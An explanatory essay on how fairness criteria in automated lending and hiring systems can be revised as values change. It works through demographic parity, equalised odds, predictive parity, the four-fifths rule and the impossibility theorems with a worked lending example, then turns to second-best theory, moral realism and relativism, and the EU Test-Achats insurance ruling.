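# Revising fairness criteria in adaptive automated decision systems as values change

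## What a fairness criterion is, and what it means to revise one

Automated decision systems are computer programs that make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job interview and which benefit claims are investigated, or prepare those decisions for an official to sign. A fairness criterion is a stated condition that the decisions must meet to count as fair, for example that a lender approve the same share of applicants in every ethnic group. US employment regulators wrote a roughly similar criterion in 1978, and computer scientists have proposed many more since about 2010. Whoever builds a system usually picks a criterion at the start and leaves it in place. The people it is applied to may never have agreed with that choice, and those who did can change their minds. This may lead someone to want to revise the criterion, which can mean anything from adjusting a number to replacing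 one idea of fairness with another.

### From a score to a decision

Most of these systems share a basic structure, which *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes in general form. A model takes what the lender knows about an applicant (income, debts, payment history) and computes a score that estimates how likely the applicant is to repay. The model has learned how those features relate to repayment from data on past borrowers, whose outcomes the lender knows. A decision rule then turns the score into a yes or a no. Under the simplest rule, the lender approves everyone who scores above a set threshold.

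A fairness criterion limits the lender to models and decision rules whose decisions satisfy a stated condition, however profitable the others might be. Once engineers write the criterion into the system, it is a fairness constraint, and they can do this at different points. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, leave the trained model alone and adjust only the last step, for instance by giving each group its own threshold. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, put the condition into the optimisation itself, so that the system minimises the decision-maker's losses among fair rules only. Real data rarely allow exact equality between groups, so a constraint normally comes with a tolerance, the amount by which a system may miss the criterion and still count as satisfying it.

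### Five criteria

In a hypothetical example, a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. Of these, 60 in A and 40 in B would repay a loan. The lender has a perfect predictor, which no real lender has, and approves exactly the applicants who would repay. In the formulas below, D = 1 means that the lender approves the applicant, Y = 1 means that the applicant would repay, and G is the applicant's group.

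Four of the five criteria belong to group fairness, the family that compares rates between groups. The simplest is demographic parity:

Pr(D = 1 | G = A) = Pr(D = 1 | G = B)

Demographic parity requires the lender to approve the same share of each group. The perfect predictor fails this test because it approves 60% of one group and 40% of the other. Hardt and colleagues see this as a flaw in the criterion, since they think decisions that match what people will actually do can hardly be discriminatory. They also point out that a lender could satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully in group A and carelessly in group B, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) considers the criterion well suited to hiring and admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions, but hard to justify for predicting crime.

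Hardt and colleagues propose equal opportunity instead:

Pr(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = Pr(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

Among the people who would repay, the same share in each group must get a loan. The perfect predictor approves all of them in both groups, so it passes. Equalised odds extends the requirement to the people who would not repay:

Pr(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = Pr(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and for y = 0

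For y = 0, the false positive rate, which is the share of non-repayers who get a loan, must also be the same in both groups. With a perfect predictor, this rate is zero in each group.

Equal predictive value, which Chouldechova calls predictive parity, starts from the people whom the lender has approved:

Pr(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = Pr(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B)

The same share of approved applicants must repay in each group, so that approval is equally good evidence that a borrower from A or B will repay. The perfect predictor also meets this criterion, with a repayment rate of 100% in both groups.

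Individual fairness makes no reference to groups. Dwork and colleagues start from a similarity metric, a function d(x, y) that gives the distance between any two applicants for the purpose at hand, from 0 for people who are alike to 1 for people who are wholly different. If p(x) is the probability that the lender approves applicant x, the condition for a yes-or-no decision is

|p(x) − p(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

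One fairness criterion requires that two people's chances of getting a loan differ by no more than the people themselves do, according to a chosen metric. Whether a system meets the criterion depends on that metric. A perfect predictor of repayment passes if applicants count as alike whenever both would repay or neither would, but it might fail if the metric also took account of, say, childhood poverty.

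### Eight more loans

The perfect predictor passes four of the five tests, at least with the simple metric. It does badly on an older test, the four-fifths rule, which comes from guidelines on employee selection that four US federal bodies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted in 1978. As codified by the EEOC (2024), the rule treats a group's selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact". This is a rule of thumb, so a smaller gap can count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are too small to be reliable. An employer may still use a procedure with a low ratio after validating it, which means showing that it is a sound way of choosing people for the job.

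The rule governs hiring, not lending, but it carries over easily as a criterion because it is demographic parity with a generous tolerance, stated as a ratio. The lender's ratio is 40/60, or 0.67, which is too low. The lender can raise it to 48/60, or 0.8, by approving eight more people in B. All 40 people in B who would repay already have loans, so these eight will not repay. In B, the false positive rate rises from 0 to 13% (8 in 60) and the predictive value falls to 83% (40 in 48), while in A they stay at 0 and 100%. Equal opportunity still holds, but equalised odds and equal predictive value do not. Individual fairness also fails, because the lender approves eight non-repayers and refuses 92 others who are exactly like them on the simple metric.

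Adding loans in B is only one way to reach 0.8. The lender could also turn away ten people in A who would have repaid, or hold a lottery that gives each non-repayer in both groups a two-in-seven chance of a loan.

| Policy | Approved, A / B | Approval ratio | Repayers who get a loan, A / B | False positive rate, A / B | Predictive value, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor | 60 / 40 | 0.67 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
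| Eight more in B | 60 / 48 | 0.80 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 13% | 100% / 83% |
| Ten fewer in A | 50 / 40 | 0.80 | 83% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
| Lottery for non-repayers (averages) | 71 / 57 | 0.80 | 100% / 100% | 29% / 29% | 84% / 70% |
| Twenty more in B | 60 / 60 | 1.00 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 33% | 100% / 67% |

The applicants are the same 200 people in every row. A lender who wants to satisfy both the ratio and equal predictive value will turn away ten creditworthy people in A. One who wants to satisfy both the ratio and equalised odds will use the lottery and make about 29 bad loans, whereas the ratio alone would require only eight. Whether a particular person gets a loan depends on which criterion somebody chose, and better prediction would not remove that choice, because the prediction here is already perfect.

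The columns also constrain one another. Chouldechova derives an equation that links a group's false positive rate (FPR) to its predictive value (PPV), to its base rate p (the share of all its members who would repay, whether or not the lender approves them), and to the false negative rate (FNR), which here is the share of repayers whom the lender refuses:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

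For group B after the eight extra loans, this gives 0.40/0.60 × 0.167/0.833 × 1, which is the 13% in the table. Since p differs between A and B, an imperfect predictor with equal predictive values must have unequal error rates of one sort or the other. This conflict was behind a well-known dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants for their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica judged it biased against black defendants based on its error rates, while its maker, Northpointe, replied that it had equal predictive value. According to Chouldechova's analysis of the data, both were right about the numbers. Chouldechova writes that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and the two sides could not use the statistics to decide which measure should matter.

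### Why a system changes, and how deeply

Suppose the lender adopts the 0.8 ratio as its constraint and approves 60 people in A and 48 in B. Data drift is a change over time in the cases a system sees, or in how their features relate to outcomes. For example, interest rates rise, household budgets tighten, and the lender, using its old thresholds, now approves 60 people in A but only 42 in B. The system's own decisions can also change the people it decides about, as when someone the lender refused has no repayment record to show the next time. Baumann classifies feedback loops of this sort. In value change, by contrast, the applicants, their scores and their repayments stay the same, but people change their minds about what is fair. They may decide that 0.8 is too lax, or that a lender should not use ratios at all.

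The lender's response can be more or less fundamental. Correction changes the decisions so that they again satisfy the same criterion. With 42 approvals in B, the ratio has slipped to 0.7, so the lender lowers the threshold in B until 48 people pass. Reweighting keeps the same criteria but changes their relative weights or tolerances. If the lender raises the minimum ratio from 0.8 to 0.9, it must approve 54 people in B, 14 of whom will not repay, and the predictive value there drops to 74%. Replacement drops one criterion and adopts another. If the lender replaces the ratio with equal predictive value, it can go back to approving 60 people in A and 40 in B. Eight people in B who would have received loans under the old criterion then get none, though nothing about them has changed.

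Correction is the natural response to drift and to the system's own effects, because in both cases people still want what the criterion describes but the system no longer delivers it. Correction does not address value change. A lender who monitors the approval ratio will see it fall when the data drift, but if the public stops believing in the 0.8 ratio, the monitor will still show 0.8 and raise no alarm. Only reweighting or replacement can realign the system with what people now think. The reasons for revision do not always match the depths of revision this neatly. Drift, for example, can lead to value change by making a criterion so burdensome that people begin to doubt it.

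The four-fifths rule is now in dispute on these grounds. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel told the EEOC on 9 June that the guidelines containing the rule are unconstitutional. The office argues that unequal outcomes matter in law only as a sign of intentional discrimination, and that a rule attaching liability to outcomes alone pushes employers into deciding by race. This argument does not rest on new data about applicants. The Justice Department presents the opinion as a step in carrying out an executive order against this kind of liability. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, a proposal to rescind the guidelines has gone to the White House for review. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026, with effect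 from January 2027, but that no final rule had yet appeared. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion neither amends the federal statute nor ends claims by private parties or under state law.

The dispute has practical consequences for automated systems. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Disparate Impact Blow Makes AI Bias Claims Even Tougher* reports that EEOC guidance, since taken down, had endorsed the four-fifths rule as a test for AI hiring tools. An employer whose software enforces a ratio of 0.8 has to decide whether to keep that criterion, even though the software works as its designers intended. It is less clear whether the wider public's values have changed. The episode reflects the position of one administration, whose lawyers describe their view as the proper reading of existing law and not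 as a change of mind.

Research on "dynamic" or "adaptive" fairness usually concerns correction rather than such cases. *The Long Arc of Fairness* (Schwöbel and Remmers, 2022), for example, uses "dynamic" for models that follow the effects of a decision policy over the middle and long term. It gives the example of European efforts to bring more women onto company boards, through quotas and other means. The decision-maker states an ethical goal, picks a metric for it, and then works out where each possible intervention would lead. This is an advance on checking a single round of decisions, and it makes the goal explicit so that others can dispute it. But the goal stays fixed in these models as the world changes, so a system that was adaptive only in this sense would keep steering towards a goal after the people affected had given it up.

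Early on, Dwork and colleagues left more room for revision. They take the similarity metric to be public and "open to discussion and continual refinement", and expect that a regulator would typically impose it or a civil rights organisation would propose it. Suppose a lender's metric counts a two-year gap in earnings as a large difference between applicants, and a regulator then decides that gaps spent caring for a child or a sick parent should not count. The formula for individual fairness stays the same, but an applicant who took two years off to nurse a parent is now similar to one who worked throughout, so the lender must give them nearly the same chance of a loan.

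## Is fairness a standard to be met or a target to be approached?

When fairness is a standard, such as an approval ratio of 0.8, a regulator can check whether a lender has met it, and a lender below 0.8 has failed. Fairness can also be treated as a target that a system approaches without ever reaching, so that a lender with unequal error rates counts as doing well if the gap shrinks every year. The difference matters for revision because a lender that misses a standard has to correct its decisions, while a lender approaching a target expects to miss it and can answer complaints about today's decisions by pointing to the trend.

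### Three kinds of shortfall

A lender that approves 60% of group A and 48% of group B misses equality by 12 percentage points, but still satisfies a rule that the lower approval rate be at least 80% of the higher one. The lender approximates equality in a numerical sense, because the gap is within the rule's tolerance.

The shortfall can also lie in the evidence, when a measured outcome is only a proxy for what matters. Fazelpour, Lipton and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic Fairness and the Situated Dynamics of Justice*, note that the tools judges use to estimate the risk of reoffending actually predict rearrest, and that a lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. The measured rates could be exactly equal between groups while the real ones differ.

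In the conceptual sense, nobody has fully defined the ideal. For example, Dwork and colleagues expect people to keep refining their similarity metric. "Approximation" is an odd word here, because nobody can measure the distance to an ideal that is not fully defined, and each revision of the metric changes that ideal.

### An argument for approximation

The case for treating fairness as a target might run like this:

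1. Several fairness criteria each capture something worth wanting.
2. Outside a few special cases, no system can satisfy all of them exactly.
3. A system can satisfy all of them roughly, and people can measure how far it falls short.
4. The less a system falls short, the fairer it is.
5. So fairness is something to approach, and no system should expect to meet it in full.

The argument applies only if people want to meet several fairness criteria at once. Someone who cares about only one can stop at the first premise. If equal opportunity is all that matters, a lender can meet it by setting a separate threshold for each group, at least on the data used to set the thresholds, and fairness is then a standard to be met.

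### Why the criteria conflict

The second premise rests on two proofs. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that risk scores can meet three fairness conditions together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. The first condition is calibration within groups. In lending, this means that of the people in each group with a score of 0.7, for example, 70% repay. The second, balance for the positive class, means that repayers have the same average score in both groups. The third, balance for the negative class, means the same for non-repayers.

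The proof is short enough to run on the lender's 200 applicants, of whom 60 in A and 40 in B would repay. If the scores are calibrated, the scores of everyone in a group add up to the number of repayers in it, so they total 60 in A and 40 in B. Let y be the average score of a repayer and x that of a non-repayer. The balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups, which gives

60y + 40x = 60 (group A)

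40y + 60x = 40 (group B)

Adding the equations gives x + y = 1, and subtracting them gives y − x = 1. The only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, so every repayer scores 1 and every non-repayer scores 0, which is perfect prediction. If 50 people in each group would repay, the two equations would be identical and many predictors would satisfy them, including a useless one that gives everybody 0.5.

For yes-or-no decisions, Chouldechova's equation leads to a similar conflict. Suppose a more realistic lender approves 80% of the repayers in each group, and 80% of its approved applicants in each group repay. It approves 48 repayers and 12 non-repayers in A, and 32 repayers and 8 non-repayers in B. This means it approves 30% of A's non-repayers but only 13% of B's. In the COMPAS data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If predictive values and false negative rates were equal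 across these two groups, the false positive rate would have to be about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants.

The proofs make no assumption about where the scores or decisions come from, so they apply to human decision-makers as well as software. But they rule out only satisfying all the criteria together. A lender who gives up equal predictive value can have equal error rates. If it wrongly refuses 20% of repayers and wrongly approves 20% of non-repayers in each group, it makes 56 loans in A and 44 in B, and the predictive values are 86% and 73%. So the second premise is true, but it leaves a choice between satisfying some criteria exactly and satisfying all of them roughly. Kleinberg and colleagues make no recommendation on how to handle the conflict.

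### What a tolerance changes

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version of their theorem. Suppose each of the three conditions need hold only to within a proportion ε. Then either the base rates differ by at most f(ε), or prediction is nearly perfect, in the sense that the average score of repayers in each group is at least 1 − f(ε). They show that this function will do:

f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4)

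The function shrinks to zero along with ε, but slowly. At a tolerance of 1% it is about 0.11, so the lender, whose base rates differ by 0.2, would need a nearly perfect predictor. At 5% it is about 0.32, and the theorem excludes nothing for this lender. The theorem constrains the lender only at tolerances below about 2.6%.

In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) counted the combinations of false positive rates, false negative rates and predictive values, in whole percentages, that two groups could have for every pair of base rates. When the measures had to be equal across groups, they found 3,640 combinations, all with equal base rates. When each measure could differ by up to ten percentage points, the count rose to 199,314. With a five-point limit, they found many combinations wherever base rates were less than 20 points apart.

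The lender can benefit from this too, but that depends heavily on how it states the tolerance and how many loans it makes. All three policies below are arithmetically possible for the same 200 applicants.

| Loans, A / B | Of these, repaid | Predictive value | Repayers refused | Non-repayers approved | All gaps within 5 points? | All ratios from 0.8 to 1.2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 40 | 48 / 32 | 80% / 80% | 20% / 20% | 30% / 13% | No | No |
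| 18 / 12 | 15 / 10 | 83% / 83% | 75% / 75% | 7.5% / 3.3% | Yes | No |
| 19 / 17 | 15 / 12 | 79% / 71% | 75% / 70% | 10% / 8.3% | No | Yes |

Under the policy with 18 and 12 loans, non-repayers in A get loans more than twice as often as those in B, but both rates are small enough that the policy passes a five-point tolerance. The policy with 19 and 17 loans passes the ratio test but fails the five-point tolerance. Each policy passes a test by refusing most of the people who would have repaid.

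Bell and colleagues used the ratios in their experiments because a small gap in percentage points can be a large relative difference when the numbers are small. Their five datasets covered school-leaving exams in Ukraine (389,322 records), pupils at two Portuguese schools (1,044), customers of a Taiwanese bank (30,000), a diabetes questionnaire from Bangladesh (520) and US census survey data (millions). From these they drew 32 pairs of an outcome and a personal attribute, such as loan default and sex. For each pair they tested whether a selection of a given size could keep all three measures between 0.8 and 1.2 times those of a reference group, without lowering the predictive value, which they capped at 70%. This worked for every size they tried in 15 pairs, and for some sizes in another 14. For diabetes by sex, where the base rates were 90% and 45%, it worked only when the selection covered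 5% to 10% of patients.

It never worked in three pairs, including loan default by education level, with base rates between 11% and 25%, and the exam in Ukrainian by sex, with base rates of 4% and 11%. The exam rates were only 6 points apart, but a small difference in points is a large proportional difference when an outcome is rare.

These findings are compatible with the impossibility theorems, which rule out exact equality and very tight tolerances but not looser ones. But the program that made the selections knew everyone's outcome, which no lender does, so the experiments show that a suitable set of people exists, but not that a model could find it. Bell and colleagues say that how to find such a model is an open question.

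Rodolfa and colleagues (2021) equalised false negative rates in four public-policy problems without losing predictive value, and Hsu and colleagues (2022) built a method that pursues demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity together. However, *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) extends the impossibility results to cases where fairness means that groups benefit equally from a resource. Measures of benefit that seem to share this aim turn out to be incompatible if they scale benefit differently.

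The third premise therefore holds in many cases, though not all. But it depends on how much difference "roughly" allows. Raising the tolerance from zero to ten points multiplied the number of feasible combinations by 55 without changing anything for any applicant. Whoever sets the tolerance decides how much of the conflict remains visible, which is presumably why Bell and colleagues want it fixed in advance, in consultation with stakeholders.

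### When closer is worse

The fourth premise, that a smaller shortfall means more fairness, is the weakest of the four, although it sounds almost like a definition. The lender who turned away ten creditworthy people in A came closer to demographic parity, but nobody in B gained anything. A defender of approximation can reasonably answer that equal opportunity got worse, so the lender is not closer to fairness overall. But judging overall fairness requires weights for the different criteria, and measurement alone cannot determine them.

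The theory of the second best raises a deeper problem. *Affirmative Action and the General Theory of the Second Best* (Blog of the APA, 2023) discusses the theory, starting from the familiar argument that race would play no part in university admissions in a perfectly just society, so we should remove it from admissions in ours. The theory gives a reason to doubt that inference. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* (Wiens, 2019) traces the theory to a theorem that the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published in 1956. When a goal depends on several variables and something stops one of them from reaching its ideal value, the best values for the others usually change too. Wiens borrows Amartya Sen's example of someone who prefers red wine to white but may still prefer either to a mixture, even though the mixture is closer to red than white wine is.

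In the lender's case, the theorem concerns two variables, the accuracy of the records and the lender's adjustment for group membership. Ideally the records are accurate and the adjustment is zero, but zero is the best adjustment only if the records are accurate. Suppose a credit bureau has recorded on-time payments less fully in group B, so that every score there is ten points too low. A lender who knows an applicant's group can add the ten points back and approve the right 60 people in A and 40 in B. If the lender stops using group as an input, the adjustment returns to its ideal value of zero. But if 12 of the 40 repayers in B have true scores less than ten points above the threshold, the lender now refuses them, and the approval ratio falls from 0.67 to 0.47.

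Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2018), as described by Fazelpour and colleagues, found a related effect in real data on applications to study computer science. They studied models designed to achieve demographic parity without using gender when making a decision, which is only possible through proxies. The models relied heavily on the applicant's subfield and favoured subfields that already had more women. As a result, women who applied in male-dominated subfields did worse.

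One reply is that these examples measure closeness on the wrong features. *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, a blog post, suggests describing each state by features that are valuable in themselves. If more of such a feature is always better, the best achievable state is plausibly also the closest to the ideal. On this view, ignoring group membership is only a means of judging people on their merits. A lender who adds the ten points back is closer to the ideal because they judge more people correctly.

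The reply works for anyone who sees group-blindness as a means. Those who think classifying people by race is wrong in itself will count the adjustment as a loss and weigh it against the 12 refusals. Wiens argues that the theorem applies at this level too. If a society cannot strike the ideal balance between freedom and equality, it should not assume that the ideal balance between freedom and security is still the right one. Wiens adds that only certain kinds of constraint have such surprising effects, and that political theorists often forget this.

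Ideals can still be useful as goals for reform. Wiens's *Assessing ideal theories* (2016) defends them against the theory of the second best, but concludes that people who specify an ideal must also study causes and compare alternatives. For the lender, this means finding out why scores in B are low before deciding whether to stop using group membership as an input.

### Paths through worse states

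Even if the ideal is a sensible goal, moving toward it may make a society less just along the way. The philosopher Gerald Gaus, who developed this point in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), gives a worked example in a later reply to critics. A society assigns each of four areas to markets, officials or democratic votes. At present, officials decide on public goods, such as roads, and markets settle private goods, incomes and jobs. This arrangement scores 50 for justice. The ideal, which scores 100, leaves only private goods to the market and puts the rest to a vote.

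Letting people vote on public goods would be an obvious step towards the ideal, but it would lower justice to 40, because incomes would still depend on the market and the rich might capture the vote. Putting officials in charge of incomes would raise justice to 60 but take the society further from the ideal. Gaus calls this choice between improving justice now and moving towards the ideal "The Choice". He thinks it becomes almost inevitable as institutions multiply and affect one another. He also thinks people can predict little about arrangements very different from their own, and writes that "as we approach the ideal, it changes before our eyes".

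An employer who wants to end up with group-blind hiring may need to begin by moving away from it. Fazelpour and colleagues cite a model of the labour market by Hu and Chen (2018), in which a temporary policy of taking group membership into account leads to a lasting state that group-blind hiring can then sustain. The conflict between fairness criteria may also ease along the way, since the impossibility theorems take base rates as given and base rates can change. But Hu and Chen knew how the parts of their simple model interact, and Gaus worries that real reformers lack this kind of knowledge.

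Wiens (2017), in *The Tyranny of a Metaphor*, accepts much of this as an account of navigation. If small changes in institutions always made small differences to justice and there was only one peak, reformers could keep climbing without an ideal. If every small change made justice jump unpredictably, an ideal would help only people with extremely precise knowledge. Reformers need an ideal in the cases between these extremes, where they will face Gaus's choice.

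Wiens objects that Gaus takes the justice scores of 40, 50 and 60 for granted. To justify calling a state ideal, someone has to compare it with alternatives using stated principles and assumptions, and Gaus's model omits that reasoning. Wiens also points out that an ideal can be useful to people who decide not to pursue it, since it shows them what they give up by settling for a nearby improvement. Gaus answers that a ranking alone also omits how similar the options are to one another, and so which of them a society can reach from where it is.

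Both points apply to the lender. An approval ratio or a gap in error rates measures the lender's distance from a described state, like Gaus's distance from the ideal, rather than providing a justice score. A shrinking gap does not necessarily mean that lending is getting fairer. The lender who turned away ten people in A reduced the gap without making its lending fairer.

### The person refused today

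A creditworthy applicant in B has a different complaint. Suppose a new model raises the share of B's repayers who get loans from 70% to 80%. This is progress under equal opportunity, but 8 of the 40 repayers still don't get loans, and the higher rate doesn't help them. Each of them can expect a fair decision on their own application, whether or not the rate is improving.

This objection has force, but it needs to distinguish a fair decision from a correct one. No real lender can promise to approve everyone who would repay, so an honest mistake does not by itself wrong the applicant. But a lender can promise to use her own file, correct errors in it and apply the same rule to her as to everyone else, and it can keep these promises in full today. If it refused her because the bureau failed to record her payments, and it knew of the problem, she has a grievance that better figures next year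 would not remedy. She might also object that repayers in B are more likely to be refused than repayers in A. That complaint is about a difference in rates, which the lender may be able to reduce only gradually.

### Judging the whole path

Fazelpour and colleagues think the underlying mistake is focusing on target states. Researchers in fair machine learning typically pick a metric, treat equality on it as the goal and adjust a model until it reaches that goal on a fixed dataset. But once a system is in use, people respond to it and other institutions act too. A lending rule that satisfies a fairness criterion today can later leave the group it was meant to help worse off.

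An alternative comes from the political theorist Jon Elster, who argues that nobody can foresee a policy's effects well enough to justify it by its results. He would judge the procedure instead. A procedure is better the more it removes known obstacles to good decisions, such as prejudice and cognitive bias, and after that one should "let the chips fall where they may". Elster calls this view impure because a good procedure can still produce a result that someone has to overturn.

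Fazelpour and colleagues agree with Elster about the limits of foresight and like his attention to how institutions reach decisions. But they think he goes too far in setting outcomes aside, because nobody can tell when to overturn a result without evaluating results. They also doubt that his own account avoids judging outcomes, because calling a habit of thought a bias means that it leads away from good decisions, which presupposes some idea of what good decisions are.

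They themselves propose judging the whole trajectory, meaning the sequence of actions and states that a system and its surroundings pass through. They name three aspects of it to assess.

One series of reforms may quickly reach a good state, while another slowly reaches a better one. Which is preferable depends on the timescale and on who is harmed in the meantime. Later progress does not excuse injustices along the way. Adding up the value of each moment is also not enough to compare the two, because an early step may be worth taking for what people learn from it, as with a clinical trial.

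Fazelpour and colleagues prefer robust reforms, which work under a wide range of conditions, even if they fall somewhat short of the ideal. In simulations of a job market by Dai, Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), one version of demographic parity in hiring worked well if every employer followed it, but its benefits shrank quickly once some did not. Versions that held up better tended to segregate the workforce, with disadvantaged candidates at the firms that complied and other candidates at the firms that did not.

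Judging a trajectory requires a model of the world, and someone has to decide what the model includes. An employer that wants to make up for past disadvantage has to include its applicants' schooling, while one that wants only to avoid doing further harm can leave it out. Because these choices depend on values, Fazelpour and colleagues recommend including several perspectives, both when building the model and when monitoring what happens afterwards.

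The proposal addresses many of the problems that defeat the simple idea of getting closer to fairness. It allows for a path that gets worse before it gets better, and it takes account of who suffers in the meantime. But it gives no general rule for trading present harm against future benefit. The omission is deliberate, but it makes the proposal hard to enforce. A regulator cannot determine whether a lender treated its applicants fairly last month from a judgement about a trajectory that may run for decades.

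### Which requirements suit which treatment

Fixed thresholds suit requirements that a decision-maker can fully meet on its own, and whose breach gives an identifiable person grounds for complaint. For example, a lender can use the right applicant's file, apply its published rule to everyone and reconsider a refusal when someone shows that the record was wrong. It would be strange to praise a lender for using the right file 95% of the time, even if that rate were improving. Excluding race as an input looks like such a requirement, because compliance is easy to check. But when the records are biased, excluding race can do harm, so whether to make the exclusion absolute depends on whether people object to racial classification itself or to its usual effects.

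It makes sense for a lender to treat equal error rates and equal predictive value across groups as targets to approach, because it cannot fully achieve all of them when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. The same applies to the quality of its evidence, since records can always be more accurate, and to goals such as equal base rates that no single lender can bring about. A similarity metric should also stay open to revision, but a lender who changes it should present this as a change of criterion, not as progress towards the old one.

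Even where fairness is rightly treated as a target to be approached, someone has to set a number and a deadline, or the lender can claim to be making progress indefinitely. The four-fifths rule combines a target with a standard. Approval ratios can be closer to or further from parity, and the threshold determines only when someone has to examine the decisions more closely, not whether they were fair.

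## When values change, does fairness itself change?

Suppose a regulator tells lenders to stop penalizing applicants for years spent caring for a sick parent. If the old rule was a mistake, the lenders were unfair to the carers they refused under it, even if everyone accepted the rule then. If fairness itself has changed, those refusals were fair at the time, and only new ones would be unfair. Philosophers disagree about which description is right, and the answer affects when a lender should revise a criterion and how it should explain the revision.

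### Three answers

Moral realists hold that there are facts about what is fair that do not depend on what anyone believes. Timothy Williamson defends a view of this kind in *Good as Usual* (2025). *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (Clarke-Doane, 2026) summarises his view as the claim that moral language often expresses mind-independent truths and that people know many of them. For a realist, a change in values is a change of belief, and the new belief may be better or worse than the old one.

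Constructivists hold that a criterion is fair if the people concerned would endorse it after suitable reflection. John Rawls gave the best-known account of such reflection in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called it reflective equilibrium. People go back and forth between general principles and judgements about particular cases, adjusting either until the two fit. For example, someone might believe that lenders should look only at an applicant's earnings record, and also that it is wrong to refuse a man whose earnings have a gap because he was nursing his mother. These beliefs conflict, so she has to revise the principle or give up the judgement.

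Realists can use this method too. In *Dynamic Ethics*, Van der Burg (2003) borrows the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's distinction between two ways of understanding the method. On the "natural" model, reflection discovers a moral truth that was already there. On the "constructive" model, people build a coherent view without claiming that it represents an underlying truth. Van der Burg prefers the constructive model.

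Relativists hold that a criterion is fair or unfair only by the standards of a particular society at a particular time. Gilbert Harman defended relativism about morality in the 1970s. Michael Walzer came close to relativism about justice in *Spheres of Justice* (1983), where he argued that a just society distributes goods according to its members' shared understanding of them. Relativism goes further than the observation that judgements of fairness vary, which realists and constructivists also accept.

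| View | When should a lender revise its criterion? | Were decisions under the old criterion unfair? | Is the revision progress? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | When it has better evidence of what is fair | Yes, if the old criterion was mistaken, even if nobody thought so | Yes, if the new criterion is closer to the truth |
| Constructivism | When the people concerned would endorse a different one on reflection | Yes, if suitable reflection at the time would have ruled it out | Yes, if better reflection produced it |
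| Relativism | When the society's standards change | Not by the standards of the time, but perhaps by today's | Only by the standards of one period or another |

A realist can still say that a practice became unfair. Suppose fairness always requires lenders to rely on good evidence. Not having a landline may once have been evidence that a borrower would be hard to trace, but it is no longer evidence of anything. A lender that still marks people down for it treats them unfairly, even though the principle hasn't changed.

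Van der Burg also points out that many moral changes are neutral adaptations. For example, ideas of privacy changed along with information technology, and the new ideas may suit the new circumstances without being better than the old ones. A lender that revises a fairness criterion for a similar reason need not call the old one a mistake.

### Insurance priced by sex

In 2011 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against charging men and women different prices for insurance. Insurers had statistical reasons for the different prices. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, women live longer on average, which matters for life insurance and pensions, and young men tend to make more expensive motor claims.

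Suppose an insurer covers equal numbers of young men and young women, and claims average €900 a year per man and €600 per woman. Under the old criterion, each person pays the expected cost for their sex. Under the new one, everybody pays €750, so each woman pays €150 more and each man €150 less, though nobody drives differently. The insurer was already meeting the old criterion, so the change replaces that criterion rather than correcting a failure to meet it.

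A 2004 EU directive required equal insurance premiums and benefits for men and women in contracts concluded after 21 December 2007, but let member states permit proportionate differences where accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. States had to review their choice after five years, but the exemption had no end date. Belgium used it for life assurance, and the consumer association Test-Achats and two individuals challenged the Belgian law. In *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice declared the exemption invalid from 21 December 2012.

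Parts of the Court's reasoning suggest that the exemption was wrong from the start. The Council of the EU argued that men and women might not be in comparable situations because their risks differ. The Court replied that comparability depends on the purpose of the law. The purpose of this directive was equal premiums, so it already treated men and women as comparable, and an exemption without an end date worked against that purpose. Yet the Court also described equality as something that Europe achieves progressively, with legislators choosing when to act "having regard to the development of economic and social conditions". It accepted that equal premiums could be introduced gradually because pricing by sex had been widespread.

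Juliane Kokott (2010), who advised the Court as Advocate General in *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others*, also made arguments that support both answers. According to Pinsent Masons, she objected to a "sweeping assumption" that sex itself explains the statistical differences, when factors such as economic and social conditions strongly influence life expectancy. If that is right, insurers had probably always been using sex as a stand-in for such factors. But a blog post on the case, *C-236/09 Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats and Others* (2011), quotes her as saying that because of social change, behaviour can no longer be clearly linked with sex. This suggests that the link was once clearer, and that the practice became unfair as the link weakened.

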